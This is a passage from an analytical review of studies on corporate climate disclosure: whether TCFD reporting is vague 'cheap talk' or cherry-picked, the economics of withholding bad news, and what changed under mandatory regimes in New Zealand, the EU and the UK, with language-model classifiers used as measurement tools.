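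Hastreiter used a stricter design, difference-in-differences, which compares how much the listed companies changed after the coalition began with how much other companies changed over the same period. The sample contained 137 listed companies and 288 other large emitters in the same sectors, with annual reports from 2014 to 2022. Hastreiter used a version of ClimateBERT to measure the share of each report that dealt with climate and with each of the four categories. The listed companies already wrote more about climate before the coalition existed, and both groups wrote more afterwards. The share devoted to climate rose by 0.17 percentage points more among listed companies, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Separate tests of the first 100 and the Plus companies, and of each category, also found no significant effect.

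This shows that listed and unlisted companies differed before any pressure began, and in a regression without company effects, such a difference can easily look like the effect of the coalition. The result from the Cheap Talk Index could still hold, because investors could persuade a company to replace a vague paragraph with a specific one of the same length, and Hastreiter's measure would not detect the change.

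### How 77.6 percent of companies can be "specific"

*Discourse vs emissions* classes 643 of 828 US-listed companies, or 77.6 percent, as making specific disclosures. This seems much more favourable, but it is a share of companies, whereas the Cheap Talk Index is a share of the commitments within one company's report.

*Discourse vs emissions* uses the ClimateBERT classifier to label each paragraph and then gives the whole report a single label. A report counts as specific if more than 40 percent of its selected paragraphs are specific, so one with 41 specific paragraphs and 59 vague ones counts as specific even though most of its paragraphs are vague. If 77.6 percent of companies have specific reports and all reports are the same length, anywhere from about 31 to 87 percent of paragraphs could be specific.

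The paragraphs differ too. Most of the documents are meant to be sustainability reports, with annual reports as a substitute, while Bingler and colleagues used only annual reports. A keyword filter selects paragraphs with terms such as "scope 1", "carbon footprint" and "net zero", which probably favours passages with figures. The specificity label covers climate text in general, not just commitments. Of the 112 companies whose reports fell below the paper's 40 percent threshold for commitments, 42.9 percent still counted as specific.

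The study covers one report per company, mostly from 2023 or 2024, so it cannot show whether reports became vaguer over time. It also does not separate TCFD supporters from other companies. Some of its figures also conflict. One passage gives the share of companies with commitments that were specific about them as 28.4 percent, while the tables give 83.1 percent. The tables are the safer source because they include the underlying counts, 595 of 716.

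The study's comparison of large and small emitters is more useful. The share of companies classed as specific rises from 66.3 percent in the group with the lowest Scope 1 emissions to 100 percent in the group with the highest, and from 68.5 percent among the smallest companies by market value to 95.2 percent among the largest. Climate Action 100+ selected its first targets for their high emissions, and most of them are very large, so they might have made more specific commitments than other companies even without the coalition. But many of the largest American emitters had been on its list for about six years when they published these reports, so investor pressure may be one reason they were so specific.

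## Cherry-picking: which items firms report and which they leave out

A company can make every commitment in its report specific and still mislead readers by what it leaves out. An airline might give exact dates for electrifying its baggage trucks but never mention the fuel its aircraft burn. The Cheap Talk Index would rate that report favourably because it covers only the commitments the company chose to publish. Critics say a company is cherry-picking when it reports favourable or easy items and leaves out unfavourable or revealing ones. Companies clearly skip the item they find hardest to produce. Evidence is mixed on whether they prefer items that reveal little, and there is not much direct evidence on whether they hide bad news.

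### Three reasons to leave an item out

A chemicals company with a plant on a flood plain might leave the cost of a flood out of its climate disclosures. If an engineer has told the board that a flood would cost £80 million, the company is hiding bad news. But it might omit the cost because it is hard to estimate, since a proper survey is expensive and takes a year. In that case, the company itself does not know how bad the news is. Or it might fill its climate section with an accurate account of which committee discusses floods and how often it meets, which reveals little, since a rival on high ground could print the same account.

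Each explanation needs different evidence. To show that companies hide bad news, researchers must find out what the news was, for example from emissions data, and check whether the companies with the worst news omit the most. If companies omit an item because of cost, those with good news will omit it too, and those with more money and staff will report it more often. Low-information reporting is easiest to detect, because researchers can see from the text alone which categories a company has filled.

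*Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of research that uses software to analyse corporate text, mentions a case that looks more like hiding bad news. Auzepy and colleagues found that banks disclosed little about the fossil-fuel industry although they had invested heavily in it. Even here, some banks may have lacked data from their borrowers.

### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that companies cannot gain by hiding bad news. Suppose companies can prove what they know at no cost, and everyone knows they have the information. The company with the best news discloses it to stand out. Readers then think less of the companies that stay silent, which gives the best of those a reason to disclose too, and so on. Economists call this unraveling.

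Suppose three companies look identical from outside but have different flood risks. Given those risks, one is worth £90 million, one £60 million and one £30 million. Investors know the three values but not which company has which.

1. If all three stay silent, investors value each at the average, £60 million.
2. The £90 million company proves its figure and gains £30 million.
3. Investors now know that the two silent companies are worth £60 million and £30 million, so they value each at £45 million. The better of the two gains £15 million by proving its figure.
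4. Investors value the last company at £30 million whether it reports or not.

The argument that investors end up with full information without a disclosure law works only for facts that distinguish one company from another. Three companies could all truthfully state that their boards discuss floods every quarter without changing what investors think any of them is worth. A company that wants to look open without affecting its valuation can therefore add as much of this material as it likes.

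### Why companies can stay silent about climate

Unraveling depends on investors knowing that a company has the information. Suppose that each of the three companies has a twin of equal value that has never worked out its flood risk, and so has nothing to disclose. The informed companies worth £90 million and £60 million still disclose. The three twins and the informed company worth £30 million stay silent, and their average value is (90 + 60 + 30 + 30) ÷ 4, or £52.5 million. Silence therefore raises the valuation of the informed £30 million company by £22.5 million, because investors cannot distinguish it from companies that never did the calculation.

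Investors face this problem with the TCFD's item on scenarios, which covers how well a company's strategy would hold up under different degrees of warming. The TCFD's *2023 Status Report* (2023) found that nearly 90 percent of the more than 200 companies surveyed considered the item somewhat or very difficult to implement. An investor who finds no scenario analysis in a report therefore can't tell whether the company left out unfavorable results or never did the analysis.

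Cost can also stop the process. If proving a figure costs £20 million, the £90 million company still discloses, because it ends up with £70 million instead of £60 million. The £60 million company would end up with £40 million if it disclosed and £45 million if it didn't, so it stays silent, and investors cannot tell it from the worst company. A real climate study costs far less than this, but the gain in valuation may be smaller still. Besides requiring consultants' fees, climate reporting may give competitors useful information, as Hejrani points out.

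Finally, investors have to penalise silence. If investors with two thirds of the money treat silence as no news, they will still value the last company at £60 million. The rest, who understand what its silence means, will value it at £30 million. If its price settles at the weighted average, £50 million, the company gains £20 million by staying silent.

In a 2022 TCFD survey, asset managers and asset owners said their main difficulty with climate reporting was insufficient information from the companies they invest in. But nearly all respondents had adopted the TCFD recommendations or planned to, so they probably cared more about the subject than most investors do.

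Investors seem to make little use of the information even when they get it. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Brié, Demers and colleagues describe their study of companies around the world that had voluntarily put a money value on their climate risks and opportunities. The estimates were large, averaging about 5 percent of a company's assets for risks and about 10.5 percent for opportunities. Yet overall they found no link between these estimates and the companies' market values or bid-ask spreads. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, and it tends to narrow when investors are better informed.

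Some companies estimated the same sum for several risks, and others entered placeholders such as "1" or "100". Using an algorithm and GPT models, Brié and colleagues judged that 42 percent of the estimates were of low quality or had too little explanation. But when they dropped the worst ones, the remaining estimates still had no link with market value or spreads, so poor quality can't be the only reason the link is missing.

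Companies had lower market values when they reported physical risks they considered imminent or transition risks they considered likely, so investors may be discounting distant and uncertain losses rather than ignoring climate altogether. Investors also seem to have missed useful information in the opportunities companies reported. Companies that reported larger opportunities later earned more green revenue, at least in Europe and in Asia and Oceania, but their share prices did not reflect this, except in a few groups of European companies.

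These results concern figures that companies chose to publish, so they don't directly show how investors respond to omissions. But investors who take little notice of a published estimate are unlikely to value a company less for leaving it out.

### What TCFD supporters added to their annual reports

The best-known evidence of cherry-picking comes from a working paper, *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (Bingler, Kraus and Leippold, 2021), which predates their Cheap Talk Index. They used an earlier version of ClimateBERT to sort climate text in annual reports into the TCFD's four categories. According to *Evaluating TCFD Reporting* (2023), the sample was 818 TCFD supporters, with reports from 2015 to 2020. Hejrani instead describes a sample of 301 companies from 2014 to 2019. Both accounts give a similarly small increase in disclosure.

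Bingler and colleagues found that disclosure had risen by only about 1.9 percentage points by 2020, mostly on governance and risk management. Disclosure on strategy and on metrics and targets was particularly low in every sector except energy and utilities. They suggest that supporters may simply have rearranged existing information to fit the template. In the abstract of the published version, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), they more bluntly call TCFD support "mostly cheap talk". Here the phrase refers to the endorsement, which seemed to change little in the reports, rather than to the share of vague commitments that the later index measures.

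It is hard to tell how small a rise of 1.9 points is. Bingler and colleagues contrast it with the TCFD's estimate of 6.0 points, but the TCFD counted how many companies addressed each item, while Bingler and colleagues' chart shows disclosure as a percentage of annual reporting. If that percentage is a share of the text, 1.9 points would add almost four pages to a 200-page report, which could hold a good deal of information. They also had no comparison group of companies that did not support the TCFD. Hejrani notes that annual reports have been getting longer in general, so some or all of the increase might have happened without the TCFD.

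Bingler and colleagues found that TCFD supporters had expanded their text on structure and process more than their text on the risks themselves. This is better evidence of low-information reporting than of hiding bad news, because the study could not observe what the firms knew about their risks and left out. Firms with small climate risks, firms with alarming ones, and firms that had never studied their risks could all produce the same pattern.

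The pattern across sectors is also hard to explain as hiding bad news. Energy companies and utilities often have the most to hide, yet they disclosed more about strategy and metrics than other sectors did. Hejrani gives three possible reasons for fuller disclosure in polluting industries: they face stricter disclosure requirements, investors and others press them harder for information, and their emissions are easier to track. Unraveling is another possible reason, since everyone knows that a coal-burning utility has emissions data and its silence would look suspicious.

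The template's materiality test may explain some of the pattern. A company that judged its climate risks immaterial could follow the template exactly, leave out strategy and metrics, and appear to cherry-pick in this study. Bingler and colleagues conclude that supporters report "primarily non-material" information, but they judge whole categories of information, not whether a particular fact would matter to a particular company's investors.

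The working paper's abstract also says that the only solution is to make voluntary reporting mandatory by regulation, but the published abstract omits this claim. The claim goes well beyond this evidence, because a mandate that followed the same template would still let companies write mainly about governance.

### How many companies report each item

For its 2023 report, the TCFD used AI to search more than 19,000 reports from 1,365 large companies for the eleven recommended disclosures. It chose the companies by size and industry, so the results describe large companies, not just TCFD supporters. The table shows how many companies covered each item for the 2022 financial year and the change since 2020.

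| Category | Item | Companies reporting it, 2022 | Change since 2020 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Board's oversight | 64% | +25 |
| Governance | Management's role | 44% | +21 |
| Strategy | Climate risks and opportunities | 62% | +26 |
| Strategy | Effect on the business | 43% | +17 |
| Strategy | Resilience under climate scenarios | 11% | +7 |
| Risk management | How it identifies and assesses risks | 36% | +22 |
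| Risk management | How it manages them | 39% | +20 |
| Risk management | Link to its overall risk management | 25% | +14 |
| Metrics and targets | Climate metrics | 71% | +13 |
| Metrics and targets | Greenhouse gas emissions | 66% | +16 |
| Metrics and targets | Climate targets | 66% | +24 |

These figures differ considerably from those of Bingler and colleagues. Companies reported metrics and targets most often, and all three risk-management items were among the five least reported. Later reporting may explain part of the difference, but the methods also differ. The TCFD included sustainability reports, where many companies put their emissions figures, while Bingler and colleagues used only annual reports. The TCFD also gave a company full credit for an item if it appeared anywhere in those reports. An emissions table may take only ten lines, while an account of the board's committees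 can run to two pages, so measuring the amount of text will make metrics look neglected even where companies report them. I think this weakens the case that companies avoid metrics, but not the complaint that many annual reports lack them.

The scenario item had the lowest reporting rate in all three years. Only 11 percent of companies reported it in 2022, and 4 percent covered all eleven items. Scenario analysis is hard to produce, and a company that does it honestly may have to admit that its main product has no future in a low-carbon economy. The low rate alone doesn't show which of these reasons for omitting it matters more.

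Differences by company size partly support the cost explanation. Among companies worth more than $12.3 billion, 16 percent reported on scenarios, compared with 5 percent of those worth less than $3.2 billion. Large companies can spread the cost of analysts and consultants over a bigger business. But about five in six of the largest companies still left the item out, and cost is unlikely to be the only reason. They may have found the methods too uncertain or disliked the results. Reporting was also more common in Europe (24 percent) than in North America (6 percent).

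Companies don't avoid every item that would let a reader judge their exposure. Two thirds of them reported emissions figures, which can also be unfavourable and revealing. There is slight evidence of selection among the largest companies, 85 percent of which reported climate targets and 79 percent emissions. At least 6 percent therefore announced a target without publishing emissions, which makes it hard for readers to check those companies' progress towards most targets.

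The TCFD used AI to look for each item whether or not it was material, so its counts don't distinguish companies that had good reason to leave an item out from companies that were hiding something. The review also did not assess quality, so a company could count as reporting its climate risks with a paragraph of generic text. The 62 percent for that item may therefore include many reports that give investors very little information.

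### Supporters compared with non-supporters

Hejrani compared American TCFD supporters with non-supporters, a control group that Bingler and colleagues lacked. Hejrani counted the words that ClimateBERT's classifiers assigned to each category and found that supporters added more text than non-supporters in every category except metrics. When Hejrani reran the test as if the TCFD had published its recommendations in 2014, 2015 or 2016, supporters showed no significant extra growth, so the gap seems to have opened after the actual publication.

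Simple cherry-picking is a less convincing explanation once the size of the changes is considered, because whether supporters appear to favour strategy or governance depends on whether growth is measured in words or in proportion. Relative to non-supporters, supporters added about eleven times as many words on strategy as on governance, and fourteen times as many as on risk management. Governance text grew fastest in proportion because annual reports had contained so little of it. Its increase equalled about 72 percent of the average amount of governance text in the sample, compared with 12 percent for strategy.

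Companies can write more about strategy without giving more useful information. The TCFD's strategy category includes descriptions of climate risks, so "severe storms could disrupt our operations" may count towards it, although almost any company could publish that sentence. American companies also have a legal reason to write this way. Hejrani cites research that describes long risk disclosures as "the cheapest form of insurance" against lawsuits.

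Hejrani's method of identifying supporters may exaggerate the difference. The list includes companies that had not officially told the TCFD of their support but had mentioned the TCFD in their filings. Mentioning the TCFD is itself writing about climate, so the search may have picked out companies whose climate sections had grown for other reasons. The evidence from share prices is also thin, because the favourable reaction to supporters' added climate text appears only in 2018, with no detectable link in 2019 or 2020. In 2018, the reaction was positive for extra text on strategy and negative for extra text on risk management.

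Even so, the study contradicts the claim that supporters only rearranged what they had already published, at least for annual reports. It does not show whether the extra text was new to investors, because a company might have copied it from a sustainability report that investors had already read.

### Whether companies hide bad news

Several studies, including Ding, Liu and Chang (2022), cited in *Evaluating TCFD Reporting*, have found that companies with higher emissions disclose more climate-related information. If hiding bad news were the main motive, heavy emitters should disclose less. *Detecting Greenwashing* interprets such results as a sign that companies use disclosure to soften controversy and improve their image. A company may also publish a great deal about climate and still leave out its most damaging fact, and a study that measures only the amount of disclosure would not detect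 the omission.

LMU Munich's *Sustainability reports* (2026) describes a study that used a language model to search about 9,000 reports from Europe's 600 largest listed companies for 501 environmental, social and governance indicators. The number of indicators that companies disclosed rose by an average of 52.4 percent between 2014 and 2023. Companies with low sustainability ratings disclosed 39.4 percent fewer indicators than the top tenth in 2014, but only 6.8 percent fewer in 2023.

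This is roughly what unraveling predicts, with the better companies reporting first and the worse ones following. But earlier EU reporting rules applied for much of the period, so the laggards may have been responding to regulation rather than to suspicious investors. Part of the 2014 gap may also reflect how the ratings were made, because rating agencies often give companies credit for disclosure itself. A company that published little could receive a low rating even if it had no bad news to hide.

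An honest company might also hesitate to report more because readers who look only at the totals could mistake fuller reporting for higher emissions. In the European data, direct emissions fell considerably over the decade, while reported indirect emissions from the value chain (suppliers and customers) grew more than fivefold. The researchers attribute most of that rise to companies covering more categories of emissions, not to more pollution.

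The most direct measure of bad news in the reports themselves comes from a 2026 working paper on the United States. Kim's *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* describes how five researchers used language models to analyse more than 15,000 sustainability documents that over 2,100 companies published between 1998 and 2023. They labelled individual sentences for specificity, quantities, negative news against the company's own interest, and "fluff", or promotional language. They modelled this last category on the legal idea of puffery, which is praise too vague for anyone to rely on.

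As more companies began to publish reports, the average report became less specific, less quantitative and more promotional, even though it contained more tables and figures. This was partly because new reporters published thin reports, but reports from companies that had been reporting for years also became less specific and less quantitative. Veteran reporters had better reports mainly because the companies that started early were different from the beginning, and longer experience did not help much.

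The results for the TCFD are more favourable. The researchers compared companies that had adopted a framework with companies that had not yet done so. TCFD adopters wrote less fluff and reported more negative news. Companies that adopted SASB, an American set of industry-specific standards, also wrote less fluff but gave fewer quantities relative to the length of their reports. The researchers found no consistent improvement across the frameworks they studied. Kim stresses that these are associations, and that companies that choose a framework may already differ from the rest.

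The result for negative news is fairly weak evidence against the claim that TCFD adopters are especially prone to hide such news. The TCFD asks companies to describe their risks, so adoption could raise the measure by adding routine warnings about storms and carbon prices. A count of negative sentences also cannot show what a company omitted. To identify omissions, researchers would need to compare each report with an outside record, such as regulators' files on accidents.

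Kim explains the overall pattern with reasoning close to the unraveling argument. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report or adopted a named framework. Failing to do so hurt a company's reputation, so companies quickly began doing both. Readers have much more trouble seeing that a report has too few quantities or leaves out bad news, because they don't agree on what a good report should contain. Kim suggests that standard-setters seek firmer agreement on this, topic by topic. A clear list would make omissions easier to notice, but companies would still need to produce the missing data, and investors would still need to care that it was missing.

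## What happened to the text when disclosure became compulsory

Supporters of mandates expect them to end cheap talk, because companies can no longer legally omit the items they find awkward. Sceptics expect companies to comply with generic text. When New Zealand made reporting compulsory, companies there covered far more of the required items. When the EU's CSRD took effect, the commitments of the largest eurozone companies became slightly vaguer. The two results are compatible, and neither has a control group of companies outside the mandate.

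### France's early mandate

Bingler and colleagues cite France's Article 173 as a successful example of compulsory reporting. The law took effect in 2016, a year before the TCFD published its recommendations. If compulsory reporting works, French reports should have improved earlier than reports elsewhere.

But a comparison that rests on one country can't easily isolate the effect of a law. If the climate content of annual reports rises by 5 percentage points in France and by 2 in Germany, the law added 3 points only if the French figure would also have risen by 2 without it. It might have risen by more, because France hosted the 2015 conference that produced the Paris Agreement, and a country that passes an early disclosure law probably has investors and politicians who are already pressing companies about climate.

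Adding more French companies to the sample doesn't help much, because any national event in those years affected all of them, so it is safer to count France as a single observation. Even if the law did nothing, France would have the largest rise among 15 countries about 7 percent of the time by chance. A better test would compare French firms that the law covered with those it didn't, and then check whether similar groups diverged in other countries. Research on Article 173 has also looked at what French institutions financed, which is a separate question from what they wrote.

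### What New Zealand companies added

New Zealand's mandate is a better test of the TCFD template because it covers all four categories. Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues (2025), in *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose*, compared 202 reports for 2023, the first compulsory year, with 643 that the same group of businesses published voluntarily for 2015 to 2022. To measure how much of the New Zealand standard each report covered, they turned the standard into 58 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company explains which governance body is responsible for climate risks or opportunities.

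For each question, software finds the ten passages in the report closest in meaning to the question, and a language model, GPT-4o, answers using only those passages. The report's score is the percentage of questions answered yes. When the researchers checked all the answers for ten reports by hand, more than 91 percent were correct.

The average score rose from 38.2 for 2022 to 64.3 for 2023. Gehricke and colleagues call this "almost doubling", though the later figure is about 1.7 times the earlier one. Some categories improved much more than others.

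| Category | Average score, voluntary reports (2015–2022) | Average score, compulsory reports (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 27.4 | 96.0 |
| Risk management | 18.0 | 74.4 |
| Strategy | 32.3 | 71.5 |
| Metrics and targets | 20.6 | 46.1 |

Governance gained almost 69 points and came close to the maximum. A company can earn a yes on the governance question above by naming a board committee in one sentence. Metrics and targets gained only about 25 points, although Gehricke and colleagues consider this section the most useful part of the standard. They attribute the small gain to the difficulty and cost of measuring climate risks.

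The law explains some of the gap, because New Zealand let companies omit certain items in their first year. About 81 percent of companies used the exemption for the expected financial effects of climate change, 77 percent for current financial effects, and 64 percent for Scope 3 emissions. The scores don't distinguish a company that lawfully postponed its Scope 3 figure from one that ignored the requirement. The low score for metrics is therefore weak evidence that companies were evading the standard, but it does mean that investors still lacked many of the figures.

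The study has no control group, so the researchers compared 2023 with the earlier trend. The average score had already been rising by about 3.4 points a year. If that trend had continued, the average would have reached about 38 in 2023, 26 points below the actual figure. A jump this large in the year the duty began is hard to explain without the law. But banks and insurers had been improving for years, and when the researchers allowed each company its own trend, the jump remained statistically clear only for corporate issuers, the listed companies outside banking, insurance and fund management.

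The law may have caused some of that earlier improvement too. Of the 31 voluntary reporters that answered a survey just before the mandate began, 15 said they had started early partly to avoid the time pressure and cost of late adoption. A comparison with the earlier trend does not count this preparation as an effect of the law.

The averages also leave out what readers gained when companies published their first reports. Suppose a company has no report for 2022 and scores 50 for 2023. Its report lowers the 2023 average, even though readers now have some information where they had none. The number of reports in the sample rose from 122 to 202 between those two years, so many companies were probably in this position.

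A yes does not show that the answer was any good. *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Aotearoa New Zealand Climate Related Disclosure Framework* (Gehricke, Ellis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for the body that sets New Zealand's reporting standards, added a measure of "information richness", the average number of relevant paragraphs per question, adjusted for the software's confidence that each paragraph is relevant. Average richness rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2023. But ten generic paragraphs about the board would raise it as much as ten precise ones, so the increase shows that companies wrote more, not that they became more specific. The follow-up also included some reports from the second compulsory year, and metrics and targets still lagged.

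The follow-up interviews raise further concerns about quality. Many firms relied heavily on consultants for scenario analysis and emissions reporting, and less well-resourced organisations tended to concentrate on compliance. Many organisations also said, particularly in 2025, that their disclosures were separate from their strategy and financial planning. Such text could easily be generic, especially if one consultant serves several clients, but the evaluation did not test how similar the reports were. Interviewees also described benefits that a text score would not measure, such as boards scrutinising climate risk more closely. There were only 18 interviews in 2025, and the entities that agreed to talk may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

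### Vaguer commitments in the eurozone

The best evidence that a mandate can make commitments vaguer comes from the EU's CSRD. In *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026) used the Cheap Talk Index to compare companies' sustainability reports for 2020 to 2023 with those for 2024, the first year under the directive. The companies were all in the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large eurozone companies.

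The median Cheap Talk Index rose from 0.550 to 0.592, or about four more vague commitments per 100. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but scores from the two periods overlap a good deal. If we picked one report from each period at random, the later one would have the higher score about two times in three.

Bax and colleagues also measured whether reports dwelt more on opportunities or on risks. A classifier labels each climate sentence as opportunity, risk or neutral, and the index for each report is then:

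**Opportunity–risk index = log [(opportunity sentences + 1) ÷ (risk sentences + 1)]**

Adding 1 to each count keeps the formula defined when a report has no sentences of one kind. A score of zero means the report has equal numbers of opportunity and risk sentences, and a positive score means it has more opportunity sentences. With natural logarithms, for example, a report with 29 opportunity sentences and 19 risk sentences scores log(30/20), or about 0.41.

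The median score fell from 0.417 to 0.001, which means the typical report went from about three opportunity sentences for every two risk sentences to roughly equal numbers of each. This change was much larger than the change in vagueness. If we again picked one report at random from each period, the later one would have the lower score about five times in six.

The text therefore became vaguer about what companies would do but less optimistic about their prospects. The second change is some evidence that companies don't always fill compulsory reports with good news. But it may not have made the reports much more useful, because generic warnings also count as risk sentences.

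Bax and colleagues warn that they had only one year of reports under the directive and no control group. A gradual trend could therefore explain the rise in vagueness. The earlier reports are on average two and a half years older than the later ones, so a steady rise of 0.017 a year in the index would produce the whole gap of 0.042 without any jump in 2024. Their tests also treat reports from the same company in different years as independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

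The researchers classified single sentences, while ClimateBERT's developers trained it on paragraphs. A company might write, "We will cut our emissions. The target is 30 percent by 2030." Together, these sentences make a specific commitment, but a classifier that reads each one separately may label the first vague. If the directive's format led companies to split their plans into shorter statements, the index could rise without any loss of detail.

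Even if the directive caused the rise, companies may not have intended it. Bax and colleagues write that firms "strategically adapt their language" to comply while keeping some flexibility, but they cannot infer a motive from a vagueness score. They also suggest more innocent explanations, including standardisation, legal caution and the use of templates while companies adjust to a new rule.

### Why fuller reports can also be vaguer

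The New Zealand and eurozone results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. For example, a company might write, "Our board's risk committee oversees climate risk, and we are committed to strengthening that oversight." In the New Zealand study, this would count as a yes for naming the responsible body, but under the Cheap Talk Index it would probably count as a vague commitment. If a law led every company to add this sentence, both scores would rise.

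The Cheap Talk Index also misses much of what a mandate might achieve. A table of last year's emissions may be useful to investors, but it doesn't change the index because it contains no commitment. The New Zealand score would count the table, but precise figures would score no higher than rough ones.

The share of vague commitments can rise even when companies make more specific ones, as in the dilution example earlier. In the eurozone reports, the typical share of specific commitments fell from 45.0 to 40.8 percent. A company with those two shares would still have made more specific commitments than before if its total commitments had grown by more than about 10 percent. This may well have happened at many companies, since total climate text increased over the period, but Bax and colleagues do not report the number of specific commitments.

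The two groups also had different amounts of room to improve. Many New Zealand businesses went from no report, or a thin one, to a full report. The fifty eurozone companies are among the largest in Europe and had already published sustainability reports for years, so a mandate may mainly change the wording of their reports.

Earlier mandates also had mixed results. Gehricke and colleagues cite Brié and colleagues (2024), who found that the EU directive that preceded the CSRD improved the quality and comparability of reports. But they also cite Peters and Romi (2013), who found that few American companies obeyed a rule requiring them to disclose environmental penalties, even though it set a clear threshold, which suggests that even a precise rule can fail without enforcement.

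Compulsory reports may also replace voluntary ones. According to Gehricke and colleagues, Oesch and Reinhart (2025) found that companies disclosed less to the CDP, which runs a voluntary climate questionnaire, after early mandates came in. Readers would lose information if the questionnaire covered details that the mandate did not. Anyone who compares only the compulsory documents from before and after a law would miss this loss.

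### British reports before and after the rules

British evidence suggests that companies start to respond before a mandate takes effect. In the Bank of England working paper *Understanding climate-related disclosures of UK financial institutions*, Acosta-Smith, Guin and colleagues (2023) examined 35 banking groups and 34 insurance groups from 2016 to 2020, when none had a legal duty to follow the TCFD's recommendations. They trained a separate classifier for each of the eleven recommended disclosures and counted how many each group covered in its annual and other reports.

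In July 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, wrote to their chief executives. It gave firms until the end of 2021 to build climate risk into their risk management, and mentioned that it was considering compulsory disclosure. Acosta-Smith and colleagues compared PRA-regulated groups that had disclosed less than average in 2017 with groups that had disclosed at least the average amount. In 2020 the low disclosers increased the number of recommendations they covered by about 2.6 more than the others did, and their largest increases were in governance.

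The letter probably caused only part of this. The high disclosers already covered about ten of the eleven recommendations, so they had little room to improve. Their count fell by about 0.8 after the researchers adjusted for other factors, so the low disclosers' own gain was closer to 1.8. Groups with an unusually low score in one year also tend to move back towards the average later. To get around the ceiling of eleven, the researchers also counted pages with relevant information. The low disclosers gained on this measure too, but the difference was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when the comparison included only groups under the PRA.

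The timing also raises doubt about whether the letter alone caused the increase. When the researchers restricted the comparison to PRA-regulated groups, the low disclosers had already gained two recommendations on the others in 2019, before the letter. The PRA had published its first formal expectations on climate risk in April of that year, so the groups may have been responding to a series of signals. This supports the idea that regulators can increase disclosure without a mandate. But like the New Zealand score, the count does not measure how specific the disclosures were.

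González Cortés, Lodh and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure Dynamism*, followed the largest British listed companies into the period of compulsory reporting. They used a version of ClimateBERT to find environmental claims in 780 annual reports from FTSE 100 companies for 2016 to 2023. An environmental claim here suggests that a product or service is good for the environment, or less harmful than competing ones. The researchers sorted the companies into five equal groups each year by the share of sentences that made such claims. In the middle group, the average share developed as follows:

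| Year | Share of sentences making environmental claims |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.85% |
| 2018 | 1.17% |
| 2020 | 2.05% |
| 2021 | 2.68% |
| 2022 | 3.11% |
| 2023 | 2.86% |

About 60 percent of the net rise came by 2020, before either the comply-or-explain rule or the 2022 mandate applied. In 2023 the share fell in every group except the one with the most claims. González Cortés and colleagues point out that companies could anticipate the mandate and may have adjusted early. That is plausible for 2020 and 2021, but the rise began in 2017. Growing public concern about climate could explain the rise equally well.

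Environmental claims are a form of self-promotion, and more of them help readers only if they are true and give some detail. The researchers measured neither, so it is generous of them to describe the rise in these claims as an improvement. A fall could even be a good sign, if companies had replaced the claims with an account of their risks.

The FCA's figure of 92 percent compliance with the TCFD does not measure the quality of reporting either. González Cortés and colleagues cite research by Gebhardt and colleagues (2024), which found that British reporting had improved with the TCFD but that its quality varied a great deal between firms.

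### Whether fear of lawsuits makes reports harder to check

A mandate may lead companies to write more cautiously if it gives shareholders more statements to sue over. In the New Zealand interviews, companies relied on consultants partly because senior managers and directors worried about their legal duties. The best evidence on how companies respond to legal risk comes from the United States. *Does Litigation Risk Shape Environmental Disclosure Decisions?* (Robinson, Skinner and Wang, 2025) examines what companies told investors after another firm in their industry was sued over its environmental disclosures.

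American shareholders can sue a company for leaving out material information or for misrepresenting it. The first risk gives managers a reason to disclose more, and the second a reason to disclose less. Outsiders can increasingly verify a company's past emissions, but nobody can show for decades that it has missed a target for 2050. A manager who worries about being sued over false statements might therefore talk less about the past and more about the distant future.

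*Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the test. The researchers found seven suitable lawsuits and studied companies in the same narrow industry as each defendant for eight quarters before the suit and eight after. The control group was companies in the same broad sector but other narrow industries. If shareholders sued a coffee company, for instance, its closest competitors would be in the first group and other consumer companies might be in the control group. The sample had 23,054 observations, each covering one company in one quarter.

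Robinson and colleagues picked out the sentences about the environment in executives' prepared remarks from each earnings call. They then calculated what share of the words came from sentences with forward-looking language, such as "by 2050". After a lawsuit, this share rose among the defendant's close competitors relative to the control group. The competitors also referred to dates further in the future. Outside the calls, they became more likely to publish emissions targets and less likely to publish their past emissions.

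Several checks suggest that managers were reacting to legal risk. The competitors' emissions did not change after the suits, so the new wording did not reflect new conduct. No similar shift followed environmental lawsuits unrelated to disclosure, or randomly chosen dates. Still, seven lawsuits are a small basis for a general rule. The published version also reports mixed evidence on whether the total amount of environmental disclosure changed, so the finding is clear only for the kind of information companies gave.

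That finding does not show that legal risk makes commitments vague as the Cheap Talk Index measures vagueness. A company that dropped last year's emissions figure and added a promise to reach net zero by 2050 would score better on the index, although outsiders could check less of what it wrote. The finding is also evidence against the idea that lawyers generally strip targets out of reports for fear of lawsuits, since companies in this sample became more likely to publish targets.

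All the disclosures in the study were voluntary. A company cannot respond to legal risk by dropping last year's emissions figure under a rule like the UK's 2013 emissions mandate. But if a rule asks mainly for descriptions, the company still has plenty of freedom to choose statements that nobody can prove false. Robinson and colleagues conclude that companies see more legal risk in disclosing past emissions than in disclosing targets, which suggests that mandates are most needed for past emissions.

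In other settings, legal risk has led companies to disclose more. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (2024) reports that after high-profile environmental suits, other companies in the industry disclosed more about pollution and released fewer chemicals. This is hard to reconcile with Robinson and colleagues' finding that lawsuits unrelated to disclosure had no effect on what companies disclosed. The high-profile cases may have alarmed managers more, or brought public attention that made it riskier to say nothing.

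In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Houston, Lin and colleagues used three legal changes to study company earnings forecasts. Managers issued more forecasts when they expected a higher risk of lawsuits and fewer when they expected a lower risk, and the effect was concentrated in forecasts of bad news. Investors can check an earnings forecast within months, so legal risk does not always push companies towards statements that are hard to verify. Warning of poor earnings early helps managers avoid a sudden fall in the share price and the lawsuit that often follows. Most climate losses are too distant to cause such a fall, which may be why managers feel less pressure to warn investors about them.

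## Whether disclosure changed companies' targets and emissions

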